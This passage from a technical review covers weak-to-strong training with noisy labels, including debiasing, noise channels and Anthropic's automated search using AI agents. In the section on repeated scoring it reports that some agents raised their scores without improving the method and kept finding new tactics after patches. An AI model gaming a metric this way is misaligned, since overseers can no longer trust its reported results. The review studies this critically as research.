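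The method still needs group labels for validation. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the worst-group result fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, 119 validation examples with correct labels and known groups were enough to avoid this drop, but someone with only weak labels has no such examples.

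### When some of the exceptions are wrong labels

Experiments confirm that wrong labels can mislead these methods. In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022), as the share of corrupted labels increased, Just Train Twice fell below ordinary training on Waterbirds, and Learning from Failure and a related method did so on colored digits. *SelecMix* (2022) explains that mislabeled examples are hard to distinguish from correctly labeled exceptions to the shortcut, as illustrated above.

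Some debiasing methods can tolerate a small amount of label noise. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), each class of digits had its own color and 1% of the images had random labels. Learning from Failure collapsed after a few iterations, but the other debiasing methods performed perfectly. The mislabeled images were the only exceptions to the color rule, so Learning from Failure had no correctly labeled exceptions to emphasize.

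A weak supervisor's labels are likely to contain both kinds of exception. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 photographs, of which 950 have typical backgrounds and 50 have unusual ones. It mislabels 40 of the unusual photographs because it follows the background, and labels the other 10 correctly. It also makes 19 random mistakes on the typical photographs. A student that has learned the background rule has a high loss on 29 examples, namely the 10 correct exceptions and the 19 random mistakes.

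Small-loss selection removes all 29 examples, so every remaining label for an unusual photograph is wrong. If the 29 examples instead get a weight of 5, correct labels for unusual photographs have a total weight of 50 and wrong ones have 40. For typical photographs, the totals are 931 for correct labels and 95 for wrong ones. A student that can distinguish the two groups then learns the right answer in both. Any weight between 4 and 49 has this effect.

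Debiasing could therefore correct a systematic error that small-loss selection would make worse, but only if the supervisor is sometimes right where the shortcut fails. If the supervisor had labeled all 50 unusual photographs by their backgrounds, none of those labels would be correct, and reweighting them would not help.

### Product-of-experts training

Another approach represents the shortcut with a second, bias-only model, which either sees only the part of the input that contains the shortcut or is too simple to learn anything else. For tasks like MultiNLI, it might see only the second of the two sentences. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) argues that a model with so little information should not do well, so any example it predicts well probably contains a bias.

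Product-of-experts training multiplies the probabilities from the bias-only model and the main model, then rescales them to sum to 1. In a yes/no task, if the main model gives the label probability *p* and the bias-only model gives it *b*, the combined prediction is

*pb* / [*pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)].

Here the product is the prediction and the given label is the target, whereas the product loss that Burns and colleagues tried used a similar product as the target. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes a version in which training updates only the main model and keeps the bias-only model fixed. After training, the main model is used alone.

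Suppose the main model has not yet learned the pattern and gives every label a probability of 0.5, while the bias-only model gives 0.9 to labels that follow the pattern and 0.1 to those that contradict it. The gradient on the main model's raw score is as large as the prediction's remaining error.

| | Bias-only probability | Combined probability | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, product of experts |
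|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label follows the pattern | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Label contradicts the pattern | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When the bias-only model already predicts the label, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the main model learns little of the pattern from that example. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) gives the same explanation. If 90% of the labels follow the pattern, the average push towards it is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, compared with 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 in ordinary training. A simpler alternative multiplies each example's ordinary loss by 1 − *b*. This gives gradients of 0.05 for examples that follow the pattern and 0.45 for those that break it, so the average push is again 0.

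Like the other debiasing methods, product-of-experts training amplifies random mistakes. A wrong label that contradicts the pattern has a gradient of 0.9 instead of 0.5. However, the method has an advantage when the supervisor always follows the shortcut. The bias-only model then predicts those labels with a probability close to 1, so they barely affect the student. The student learns little about the affected inputs, but it doesn't learn the mistakes either, and can fall back on what it knows from pretraining and other examples.

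This requires a bias-only model that captures the supervisor's mistakes but not its correct answers. The supervisor itself can't fill this role because, with soft labels, the combined prediction would match every weak label if the student predicted 0.5 for everything, and the student would learn nothing. Even a deliberately limited model can pick up real evidence. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* cautions that not all the success of a model that ignores word order comes from bias. The second model also makes training slower, as *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) points out.

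### Why the supervisor's bias is usually unknown

All these methods need some information about the bias. Group DRO needs the groups, and product-of-experts training requires knowing which features the shortcut relies on. Just Train Twice needs a shortcut that a briefly trained model learns first, as well as validation data to check whether the method has worked. Methods for discovering unknown biases, such as clustering the data or searching for groups with a high loss, have the problem described earlier, that a weak label may itself cause the high loss.

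Guessing where a weak model fails is risky. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty and found that it tended to rank longer ones as harder. But they suggest that some longer questions may be easier for small models because they provide more context. A developer who assumed that a weak supervisor struggles with long questions might correct for the wrong pattern.

Unlabeled data and weak labels may not be enough to determine whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. In an example by Li and Cai, the same inputs and weak labels are compatible with two different sets of correct answers. Under one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and under the other it is 3 lower. Comparing several supervisors doesn't remove this ambiguity, because we can learn from their disagreements how their errors differ but not which errors they share. Li and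 Cai show that correct labels can resolve it. The number of correct labels needed to choose how to combine *m* supervisors depends on at most *m* − 1 unresolved directions, however complex the student's representation is.

No published work appears to have tested group DRO, Just Train Twice or product-of-experts training with a bias-only model on a weak-to-strong benchmark. Burns and colleagues discuss debiasing only as related work. They tried two techniques for making fine-tuned models more robust to changes in the data, averaging the student's weights and training a new output layer before the other layers, but neither helped. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas from their automated search into eleven categories, none of which is debiasing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* addresses a related problem by learning how much weight to give each of several supervisors,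 but it does not model a shortcut.

### Group imbalance in weak-to-strong training

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) is the most relevant study of shortcuts. In its setup, the shortcut works for a majority group and fails for a minority group. The minority's share can differ between the data that trains the supervisor (*m*_sup), the data that the supervisor labels for the student (*m*_stu) and the test data (*m*_test).

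Their theory covers regression with a linear layer on top of fixed features. In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful. Apart from a common factor, the expected squared errors are then

supervisor's error = *k* + *D*(*m*_test − *m*_sup)²

student's error = 1 + *D*(*m*_stu − *m*_sup)².

Here *k* is at least 2 and rises with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the groups, while *D* measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The student's error therefore grows with the squared difference between the minority shares in the two training sets. When the shares are equal and there are enough weak labels, the student always outperforms its supervisor.

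Suppose *k* is 2, *D* is 20 and the test data are balanced. A supervisor trained on data with a 10% minority has an error of 5.2. Its student has an error of 1.0 if the student's data also have a 10% minority, but 4.2 if they are balanced. A supervisor trained on data with a 40% minority has an error of 2.2, and a student whose data have a 10% minority does worse than this supervisor, with an error of 2.8. More weak labels would not reduce the student's error.

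Balancing the student's data can make the student worse because this student can't represent how the supervisor's errors differ between groups. It learns the average of those errors over its own data, and that average tends to be smallest when its data has the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data. If the two models represent the groups in similar ways, the best mix for the student can differ from the supervisor's, and the gain is usually smaller.

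The theory assumes that both models could learn the task perfectly from unlimited data, so the supervisor's errors come only from a small training set with noisy labels. It doesn't cover errors caused by the supervisor's limited capability, which are the ones that concern Burns and colleagues.

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the predictions on image classification, using five pretrained vision models that form ten supervisor–student pairs. They kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only a classifier on top. The datasets were Waterbirds, BFFHQ (faces, with age and gender correlated), ImageNet-9 (objects on typical backgrounds) and BG-COCO, a set they built from cats indoors and dogs outdoors. Minority groups made up 5%, 0.5%, 0% and 5% of the original training sets, respectively. All test sets were balanced.

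When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's lead over the supervisor in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the supervisor was trained on the original, imbalanced data, balancing the student's data reduced that lead in 32 of 40. These results support the prediction that a mismatch is harmful, though the comparisons used the student's lead, not PGR.

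### Retraining on confident examples

Liu, Dong and Lei also propose a method for handling mismatched data without group labels. After naive training, they select the examples on which the student's prediction is most confident, whether or not it agrees with the weak label. They then retrain the student on the weak labels of those examples using generalized cross-entropy. The table shows the average improvement over naive training as a percentage of the naive student's accuracy, so a 5% improvement on 80% accuracy is 4 percentage points.

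| Dataset | Group balance: supervisor's data, student's data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Balanced, imbalanced | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| Waterbirds | Imbalanced, balanced | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | Balanced, imbalanced | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| BFFHQ | Imbalanced, balanced | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | Balanced, imbalanced | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| BG-COCO | Imbalanced, balanced | 4.5% | 3.7% |
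| ImageNet-9 | Balanced, imbalanced | 12.2% | Not defined |
| ImageNet-9 | Imbalanced, balanced | 11.2% | Not defined |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 cases, where each case is a model pair on one dataset with one kind of mismatch. Individual results ranged from a 3.5% loss to a 24.1% gain.

When the supervisor's data were imbalanced, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all their weak labels were correct. Retraining on them brings the share of minority examples in the student's training data closer to that in the supervisor's. Just Train Twice instead emphasizes the minority group. Discarding minority examples probably helps here because a supervisor that relies on the shortcut mislabels many of them.

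Both parts of the remedy improved average accuracy. With an imbalanced supervisor, retraining on all the examples instead of just the confident ones lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while replacing generalized cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0 points. With a balanced supervisor and imbalanced student data, replacing the loss function had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

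On Waterbirds, the remedy also improved average accuracy more than the confidence loss did, by 5.2 percentage points with a balanced supervisor and 5.9 with an imbalanced one. The confidence loss therefore improved average accuracy by only about 1% to 2%. But the confidence loss did much better on the worst group with an imbalanced supervisor, where the remedy improved accuracy by 32.2%, only 3.4 percentage points more than the confidence loss did.

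The remedy uses some knowledge of the bias. Liu, Dong and Lei searched over the share of examples to keep and the form of the loss. When the supervisor's data were imbalanced, they considered only shares of up to 60%, to filter out the minority. They took any validation data they needed from the balanced test set. A developer with only weak labels would have to make these choices without a balanced sample, and perhaps without knowing which dataset was imbalanced.

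## Modelling the supervisor's error rates, and an automated search across methods

Debiasing methods require some knowledge of the shortcut behind a supervisor's mistakes, while a noise channel describes only how often the mistakes happen, as the probability of each weak label given the correct answer. With accurate rates, the student can infer the probable correct label. In April 2026, an automated search at Anthropic found a method of this kind with a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the best hand-tuned method. The search also produced filtering, curriculum and smoothing methods, making it the broadest trial so far of noisy-label ideas in weak-to-strong training.

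### One table for the whole dataset

The simplest channel is the transition matrix for class-dependent noise. The table below describes the supervisor from an earlier example, which labels 40% of true yeses as no and every true no correctly.

| Correct answer | Labeled yes | Labeled no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No | 0 | 1 |

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives two ways to train with such a table. One, forward correction, uses the table to convert the student's prediction into a probability for each possible label, then compares the result with the label given. If the student gives yes a probability of *p*, a yes label should appear with probability 0.6*p*, so the loss is −log(0.6*p*) for a yes label and −log(1 − 0.6*p*) for a no label.

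In the earlier example, the correct answer was yes for 60% of the inputs but only 36% of the labels were yes, so a naive student answers no. The corrected loss is lowest when 0.6*p* = 0.36, so the student gives yes a probability of 0.6 and answers yes. The student doesn't use the table after training.

Backward correction uses the inverse of the table to change the loss. In this example, the loss for a no label stays the same and the loss for a yes label becomes

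1.67*L*_yes − 0.67*L*_no.

When the correct answer is yes, the average loss is 0.6(1.67*L*_yes − 0.67*L*_no) + 0.4*L*_no, which equals *L*_yes, so the supervisor's mistakes cancel out on average. But the corrected loss can be negative, and the inverse can be numerically unstable. Patrini and colleagues got better results with forward correction.

In a yes/no task, a single table can do little more than move a cut-off. Let *a* be the share of true yeses labeled no, and *b* the share of true noes labeled yes. Given enough data, a flexible student trained with forward correction answers yes wherever the share of yes labels exceeds

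(1 − *a* + *b*)/2.

The cut-off is 0.3 for the supervisor in the table, compared with 0.5 for naive training. If the two error rates are equal, the cut-off stays at 0.5, and the correction changes the student's confidence but not its answers. For the supervisor that mislabels every long input, both error rates are 30%, because 30% of inputs are long and length is unrelated to the answer. The correction therefore fixes none of the mistakes.

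Patrini and colleagues estimate the error rates from "perfect examples", inputs that certainly belong to one class. If an input is certainly a yes, any no label is a mistake, so its probability of receiving a no label equals the error rate for the whole class. A network trained on the noisy labels can estimate that probability. In their experiments, estimating the error rates was the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness.

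The estimate is likely to be worse for a weak supervisor, because it probably makes the fewest mistakes on the most obvious inputs. The table would then show almost no errors, and the correction would change almost nothing. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still describes class-dependent noise as the standard assumption and notes that it has worked in practice even where noise may vary between inputs. This is reassuring when the variation is moderate, but a supervisor that is reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones is an extreme case.

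### Error rates that depend on the input

A channel with a separate table for each input could represent a supervisor that fails on long questions, but it is much harder to estimate. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that for *K* classes, the *K*² constants in the table become *K*² functions of an input that may have a million dimensions.

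Even unlimited weak labels would not determine these functions. If *q* is the probability that the correct answer to a given input is yes, then

P(label is yes) = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*.

The weak labels determine only the left-hand side, and *q*, *a* and *b* are unknown. The first two rows below come from *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022), and the third is an additional example.

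| Probability that the answer is yes | True yes labeled no | True no labeled yes | Probability of a yes label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the third row, the correct answer is always no, but 70% of the labels are yes. The two error rates sum to 0.8, so this case satisfies the usual assumption that they sum to less than 1. Collecting more labels would only confirm the 70% figure.

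Several independent labels for the same input help in estimating the supervisor's error rates, because how often the labels agree is further evidence, but two labels per input are not enough to determine the rates. The first version of Liu's paper gives an example with two cases. In the first, the correct answer is yes with probability 0.7, and the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time whether the correct answer is yes or no. In the second, the correct answer is yes with probability 0.8, and the supervisor is wrong 24.2% of the time when it is yes and 7% when it is no. In both cases, about 62% of labels are yes, 46% of pairs are both yes and 22% are both no, so pairs of labels can't show which case is true. The cases differ once there is a third label, since all three labels are yes 36.1% of the time in the first case and 34.8% in the second.

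Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three labels are in general necessary and sufficient, provided that the labels are informative, share the same error rates and are independent of one another given the correct answer. Even then, one cannot tell from the labels which class is which. If the correct answers were reversed, a supervisor that is wrong 80% of the time would produce the same pattern of agreement as another that is right 80% of the time, so one still has to assume that the supervisor is usually right.

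A fixed supervisor gives the same answer each time it labels the same input, so researchers look for other sources of extra labels. One option is to use the labels of the input's two nearest neighbours, assuming that all three inputs share the same correct answer and error rates. Liu, Cheng and Zhang cite measurements in which more than 99% of examples shared their correct answer with both neighbours when the features came from a network trained on correct labels. When the network was trained on noisy labels, the share was mostly around 80%.

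*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes the weaker assumption that similar inputs have similar tables. Another approach divides the inputs into groups that each share one table. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that, in a yes/no task with known groups, two informative features are enough if they are independent given the correct answer. If there are two groups and group membership is unknown, their guarantee requires seven such features.

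The most direct solution is to use several supervisors. In *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024) study data in which most examples share one table of error rates and a few do not. They show that one annotator's labels are not enough to detect the exceptions or to recover the noise-free classifier, but that labels from several annotators make both possible under certain conditions. Li and Cai show that knowing the supervisors' training rules can also help, by reducing what the unlabeled data leave undetermined.

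Most of these substitutes fail when similar questions or different supervisors share the same mistakes, because the agreement makes wrong labels look reliable.

### Combining the weak label with the student's prior

In weak-to-strong training, the student can provide the second source of information, because pretraining often gives it some idea of the answer. Let its probability for label 1, before it sees the weak label, be the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing the weak label is

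posterior = prior × P(weak label | 1) / [prior × P(weak label | 1) + (1 − prior) × P(weak label | 0)].

Suppose the prior is 0.8 and the weak label is 0. If the supervisor gives label 0 to 30% of the examples whose correct label is 1 and 70% of those whose correct label is 0, the posterior for label 1 is

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The weak label lowers the probability but leaves the answer unchanged. The posterior would stay at 0.8 if the supervisor gave label 0 equally often whatever the correct label, and would fall to 0 if the supervisor never made mistakes.

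The product loss that Burns and colleagues tried is a special case of this formula. With a soft weak label of 0.3 and a student prediction of 0.8, the product loss also gives a target of 0.63. It uses the supervisor's probability as a measure of the supervisor's reliability, whereas a channel estimates that reliability from the data.

Expectation-maximization (EM) can estimate the supervisor's error rates by alternating between two steps. The first uses Bayes' rule and the current error rates to compute the posterior probability that each example's true label is 1. The second re-estimates the rates from these posteriors, counting an example with a posterior of 0.63 as 63% label 1 and 37% label 0.

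Suppose the student gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 on every question, and the supervisor contradicts that answer on 40% of them. If the student really is right 80% of the time and the supervisor errs independently at rate *e*, the rate of disagreement is

0.8*e* + 0.2(1 − *e*) = 0.2 + 0.6*e*.

Setting this to 0.4 gives *e* = 0.33. Starting from a guess of 0.30, EM moves to 0.31 after one round and then approaches 0.33.

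Shared mistakes can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40% of the questions, including all of the 20% on which the student is wrong. The two models then disagree on only 20%, and the equation gives *e* = 0. Every posterior equals the weak label, so the method becomes naive training, even though the student was right in every disagreement.

Researchers used EM with neural networks well before weak-to-strong training. Hedderich and Klakow (2018) describe a version by Bekker and Goldberger that retrains the network in every round, which makes it hard to apply to complex networks. Van den Berg later used it on several tasks and got small improvements in recognizing names in automatically labeled text. *Training Deep Neural-Networks Using a Noise Adaptation Layer* (Goldberger and Ben-Reuven, 2017) avoids the retraining by adding an output layer that converts predictions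 of the correct label into predictions of the noisy one. The paper also includes a version in which the conversion depends on the input.

### The automated search

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents based on the company's language model, Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. They chose this pair because the performance gap was substantial, the supervisor did better than chance, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

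The agents worked mainly on chat preferences. The training questions came from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, and the test questions came from those two plus RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' environments, so an agent had to submit its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR.

Each agent could freely propose ideas, write code and train models, and could read the others' findings and code. The researchers gave each one a different but vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas, mostly self-training, and reached a PGR almost three times the hand-tuned 0.23. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the search took five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, and cost about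 $18,000.

Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods: training on all the weak labels, training on the confident ones, eliciting answers from the student without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The agents and the researchers therefore differed in how much effort they put in. The agents could also invent and combine methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones.

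### The methods it found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. These do not include the one that reached 0.97.

| Method | Additional information from the student | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe and evolutionary search | Internal activations and consistency of its answers | 0.93 |
| Input-dependent channel with EM | Its answers before and after fine-tuning | 0.78 |
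| Selection by fit with representations | Internal representations before fine-tuning | 0.75 |
| Confident-first curriculum | None | 0.68 |
| Adaptive label smoothing | Its predictions and changes in its training loss | 0.62 |
| Best hand-tuned baseline | Depends on the method | 0.23 |

The channel method starts by asking the student, before any fine-tuning, which reply is better. It uses several differently worded prompts and shows the replies in both orders. The difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers is the margin, and the margins together determine the prior. The method then works as follows:

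1. For each example, it records the supervisor's confidence, the student's average margin, how much the margin varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
2. It fits two logistic functions of these four features, one for the probability of label 1 when the correct label is 1 and one for when it is 0.
3. It combines the fitted channel with the prior by Bayes' rule and adjusts how sharp the resulting probabilities are.
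4. It fine-tunes the student on these probabilities, re-estimates the channel using the student's new predictions, and calculates new probabilities. It does this twice.

The channel has only ten parameters: four weights and a constant for each of two functions. This restriction and the student's prior replace the extra labels that the identifiability theorem requires, but they do not guarantee that the estimated error rates are correct. One of the four features is whether the weak label agrees with the student, so the channel partly uses the weak label to predict itself. It is safer to regard the method as an effective rule for weighting the two models' predictions than as a measurement of the supervisor's error rates.

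The selection method, which the agents called Overlap Density, scores each weak label by how well it fits the student's representations. The score has four parts. The first measures whether a logistic regression trained on other examples predicts the label, and the second is the share of neighbours with the same label. The third favours examples in densely populated regions. The fourth favours moderately uncertain labels, with probabilities near 0.11 or 0.89, because very confident labels may reflect a shortcut and very uncertain ones may be noise. The student trains on the half of the examples with the highest total scores, balanced between the classes.

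This result is surprising because EleutherAI's filters, which also used neighbours and logistic regression, did poorly. The agents' version removes half the data instead of a tenth, and it fits its regression without the label being checked. But labels that are consistently wrong still score well on the first two parts. Wen and colleagues do not report what each part contributes, so it is unclear whether the method detects wrong labels or mainly selects examples useful for other reasons.

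The curriculum first trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples with the most confident weak labels, then for three passes on all the data at half the learning rate. This is meant to teach the student the reliable labels first and limit how much the noisier ones change it afterwards. Unlike confidence thresholding, the curriculum keeps the hard examples.

Adaptive label smoothing, the loss-based method from the section on co-teaching, moves labels towards 0.5 only for the 40% of examples whose training loss falls least. The less the loss falls, the further the label moves. With a quadratic curve, a label of 0.9 would become 0.875 at the 30th percentile of loss reduction and 0.675 at the 10th. This resembles bootstrapping because students' predictions replace the weak labels, but each prediction comes from a student that did not train on that example.

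The method that reached 0.93 depends much less on modelling label noise. It trains a probe without labels on the student's activations to find a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. This training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then gives high weight to examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree, and very low weight to the others. The student trains for one pass on examples sampled by these weights.

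After that, the method stops using the weak labels. It makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves in the directions that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies change places. If *p* is the student's probability that reply A is better, and *p*′ its probability that B is better when the order is reversed, the score for an example is

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*′)|) × |2*p* − 1|.

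A student with *p* = 0.9 and *p*′ = 0.2 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that always prefers the first reply, with *p* = *p*′ = 0.9, scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A consistently wrong student would score as well as a consistently right one, so the method works only if the earlier steps have steered the student towards correct answers. Finally, the method combines 16 separately trained students.

The PGR of 0.93 therefore comes from unsupervised elicitation, consistency training and averaging as well as from the treatment of weak labels. The four methods closer to noisy-label learning scored 0.62 to 0.78, still roughly three times the hand-tuned result. The curriculum's score is the hardest to explain, because training on confident labels was one of the hand-tuned baselines and scored no more than 0.23, yet adding a gentler second phase on all the data apparently raised PGR to 0.68.

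### Repeated scoring and transfer

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was in effect a validation set, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Picking the highest of many scores overstates how good that method is. If 100 equally good methods were scored with a random error in PGR whose standard deviation was 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.13 too high on average. An error of that size can't account for an increase from 0.23 to 0.78, but it could reverse the order of methods that scored 0.62 to 0.78.

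The agents could also use each score to adjust their next attempt, which allows more overfitting than choosing from a fixed list. Some agents raised their scores without improving the supervision method. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues had not foreseen the tactics, and new ones kept appearing after they patched the environment.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the study as a case of agents optimizing against an alignment metric. They argue that people must still judge whether such results hold outside the experiment and whether the agents have improved only the metric. Wen and colleagues also recommend testing on entirely new datasets. A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used a separate evaluator to keep the held-out data isolated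 from its agents.

Anthropic took the two methods that scored highest on the chat task and tested them on checking mathematics and code. The researchers could adjust the settings for each new task but could not add or remove parts of the method. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result is about twice the best hand-tuned one. These results are the strongest evidence that the search found something useful beyond the original test set.

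The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before fine-tuning, which were much less accurate on code. A method that treats those answers as evidence can override correct weak labels when they are less accurate than they appear.

The researchers then tried the channel method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the EM method that had scored 0.78.

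Wen and colleagues attribute this to weak margins, meaning that the base model had little preference between the replies. Weak margins matter because, by Bayes' rule and with the error rates from the earlier example, the prior for label 1 must exceed 0.7 to overturn a weak label of 0. A prior of 0.55 gives a posterior of only 0.34, so the answer still matches the weak label and the student trains on much the same labels as before.

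The problem may come from how the researchers prompted the model. They asked only for a one-token choice between A and B, and did not try letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the full replies.

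## Why the gains are often small

Methods that work from weak labels alone have usually added little to naive training. The larger gains have mostly come from methods that also use correct answers or what the student already knows. One argument would explain both results:

1. Most noisy-label methods recognize a wrong label by its irregularity. It conflicts with the labels of similar inputs, or the student is slow to fit it.
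2. A weak supervisor's mistakes are partly regular, because they reflect what the supervisor can't do.
3. A capable student can learn the regular mistakes along with the task.
4. The learned mistakes then look like part of the task, so the weak labels alone can't reveal which of them are wrong.

Noisy-label methods can still detect irregular mistakes, but naive training already averages many of them out. If the argument is right, these methods mainly remove mistakes that were doing little harm.

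The claim about irregularity applies to small-loss selection, neighbour-based filters and robust losses. It doesn't apply to the confidence loss, which favors the student's answers over the labels, or to the trust functions that Uzunoğlu and colleagues train on correct answers to other questions. Both exceptions are consistent with the argument because they use information that the weak labels lack. It is harder to establish whether students learn their supervisors' mistakes.

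### Signs that students copy mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured how often a student and its supervisor gave the same answer to a test question. After naive training, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three testbeds and at every model size. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right, so Burns and colleagues interpret the extra agreement as the student copying its supervisor's mistakes.

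In a yes/no task, the share of copied mistakes follows from three numbers. Where the supervisor is right, the student is correct exactly when it agrees. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student is correct exactly when it disagrees. If *a* is the supervisor's accuracy and *m* is the share of its mistakes that the student repeats, then

student's accuracy − agreement = (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*m*).

Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student is 76% accurate, and they agree on 84% of the questions. Then the student repeats about 63% of the supervisor's mistakes (*m* ≈ 0.63). Whenever the student agrees with the supervisor more often than it answers correctly, it repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

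Agreement with the weak supervisor alone overstates how much the strong model imitates it, because both models can make the same mistakes on hard questions without any copying. For example, a model that never saw the weak labels might be 90% accurate and err only on questions that a 70% accurate supervisor also gets wrong. In a yes/no task, the two would give the same wrong answers to those questions, so they would agree 80% of the time, ten points above the supervisor's accuracy.

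Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the single pass through the data. The student had not seen any example twice, so it must have been learning something about the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new examples, rather than memorizing individual labels. When the models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

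On the NLP tasks, PGR was about 0.15 higher at the student's best point in training than at the end. In reward modelling, it was about 0.05 higher. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest point on a noisy curve slightly exaggerates these differences.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same sequence in a mathematical model where a linear network supervises a small nonlinear one. When data is plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can undo some of the improvement.

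### The limit of perfect imitation

Yao and colleagues prove how closely a student's error is tied to its supervisor's. Let *D* be an f-divergence averaged over inputs, *F* the correct labeling, *W* the supervisor and *S* the student. Then

|*D*(*S*, *F*) − *D*(*W*, *F*)| is at most of order √*D*(*S*, *W*).

The difference in error between a student and its supervisor is limited by how much they disagree. For accuracy, this means the student can beat its supervisor by at most the share of questions they answer differently. To improve from 70% to 90%, it has to disagree on at least 20% of the questions.

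A second version covers a student trained on *n* weak labels. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the difference in error is at most of order

√*D̂*(*S*, *W*) + (*C*/*n*)^¼ + (log(1/*δ*)/*n*)^¼.

Here *D̂* is the disagreement on the training data, and *C* measures the complexity of the functions that fine-tuning can produce. A student that fits every label makes the first term zero. The other two terms halve each time the data grow 16-fold, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student is exactly as good as its supervisor.

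The result holds for every loss in the family, including forward and reverse KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance, so switching between them can't help a student that fits all its labels. To improve on its supervisor, the student has to keep some disagreement with it, for example through early stopping or a restriction on the functions it can learn. But the bound limits both improvement and decline, so disagreement can also make the student worse than its supervisor.

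For linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same split as Li and Cai between error the student inherits and error it filters out. More unlabeled data reduces the student's own fitting error but not the error it inherits. If the supervisor lacks a relevant feature, matching its labels prevents the student from learning information it otherwise could.

### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

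Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though the researchers trained them to imitate the supervisors and didn't use early stopping. If greater capability made students better at learning mistakes, larger students should have copied more of them. The trend was especially strong on the questions that the supervisor got wrong, and it persisted when the researchers measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Earlier work on knowledge distillation had similarly found that models struggle to fit another model's predictions even when they have the capacity to do so.

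This finding may explain why several standard methods for reducing overfitting did little. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA to keep students from imitating the weak labels, and none helped significantly. They suggest that these methods could matter more for a student that fits the weak labels well.

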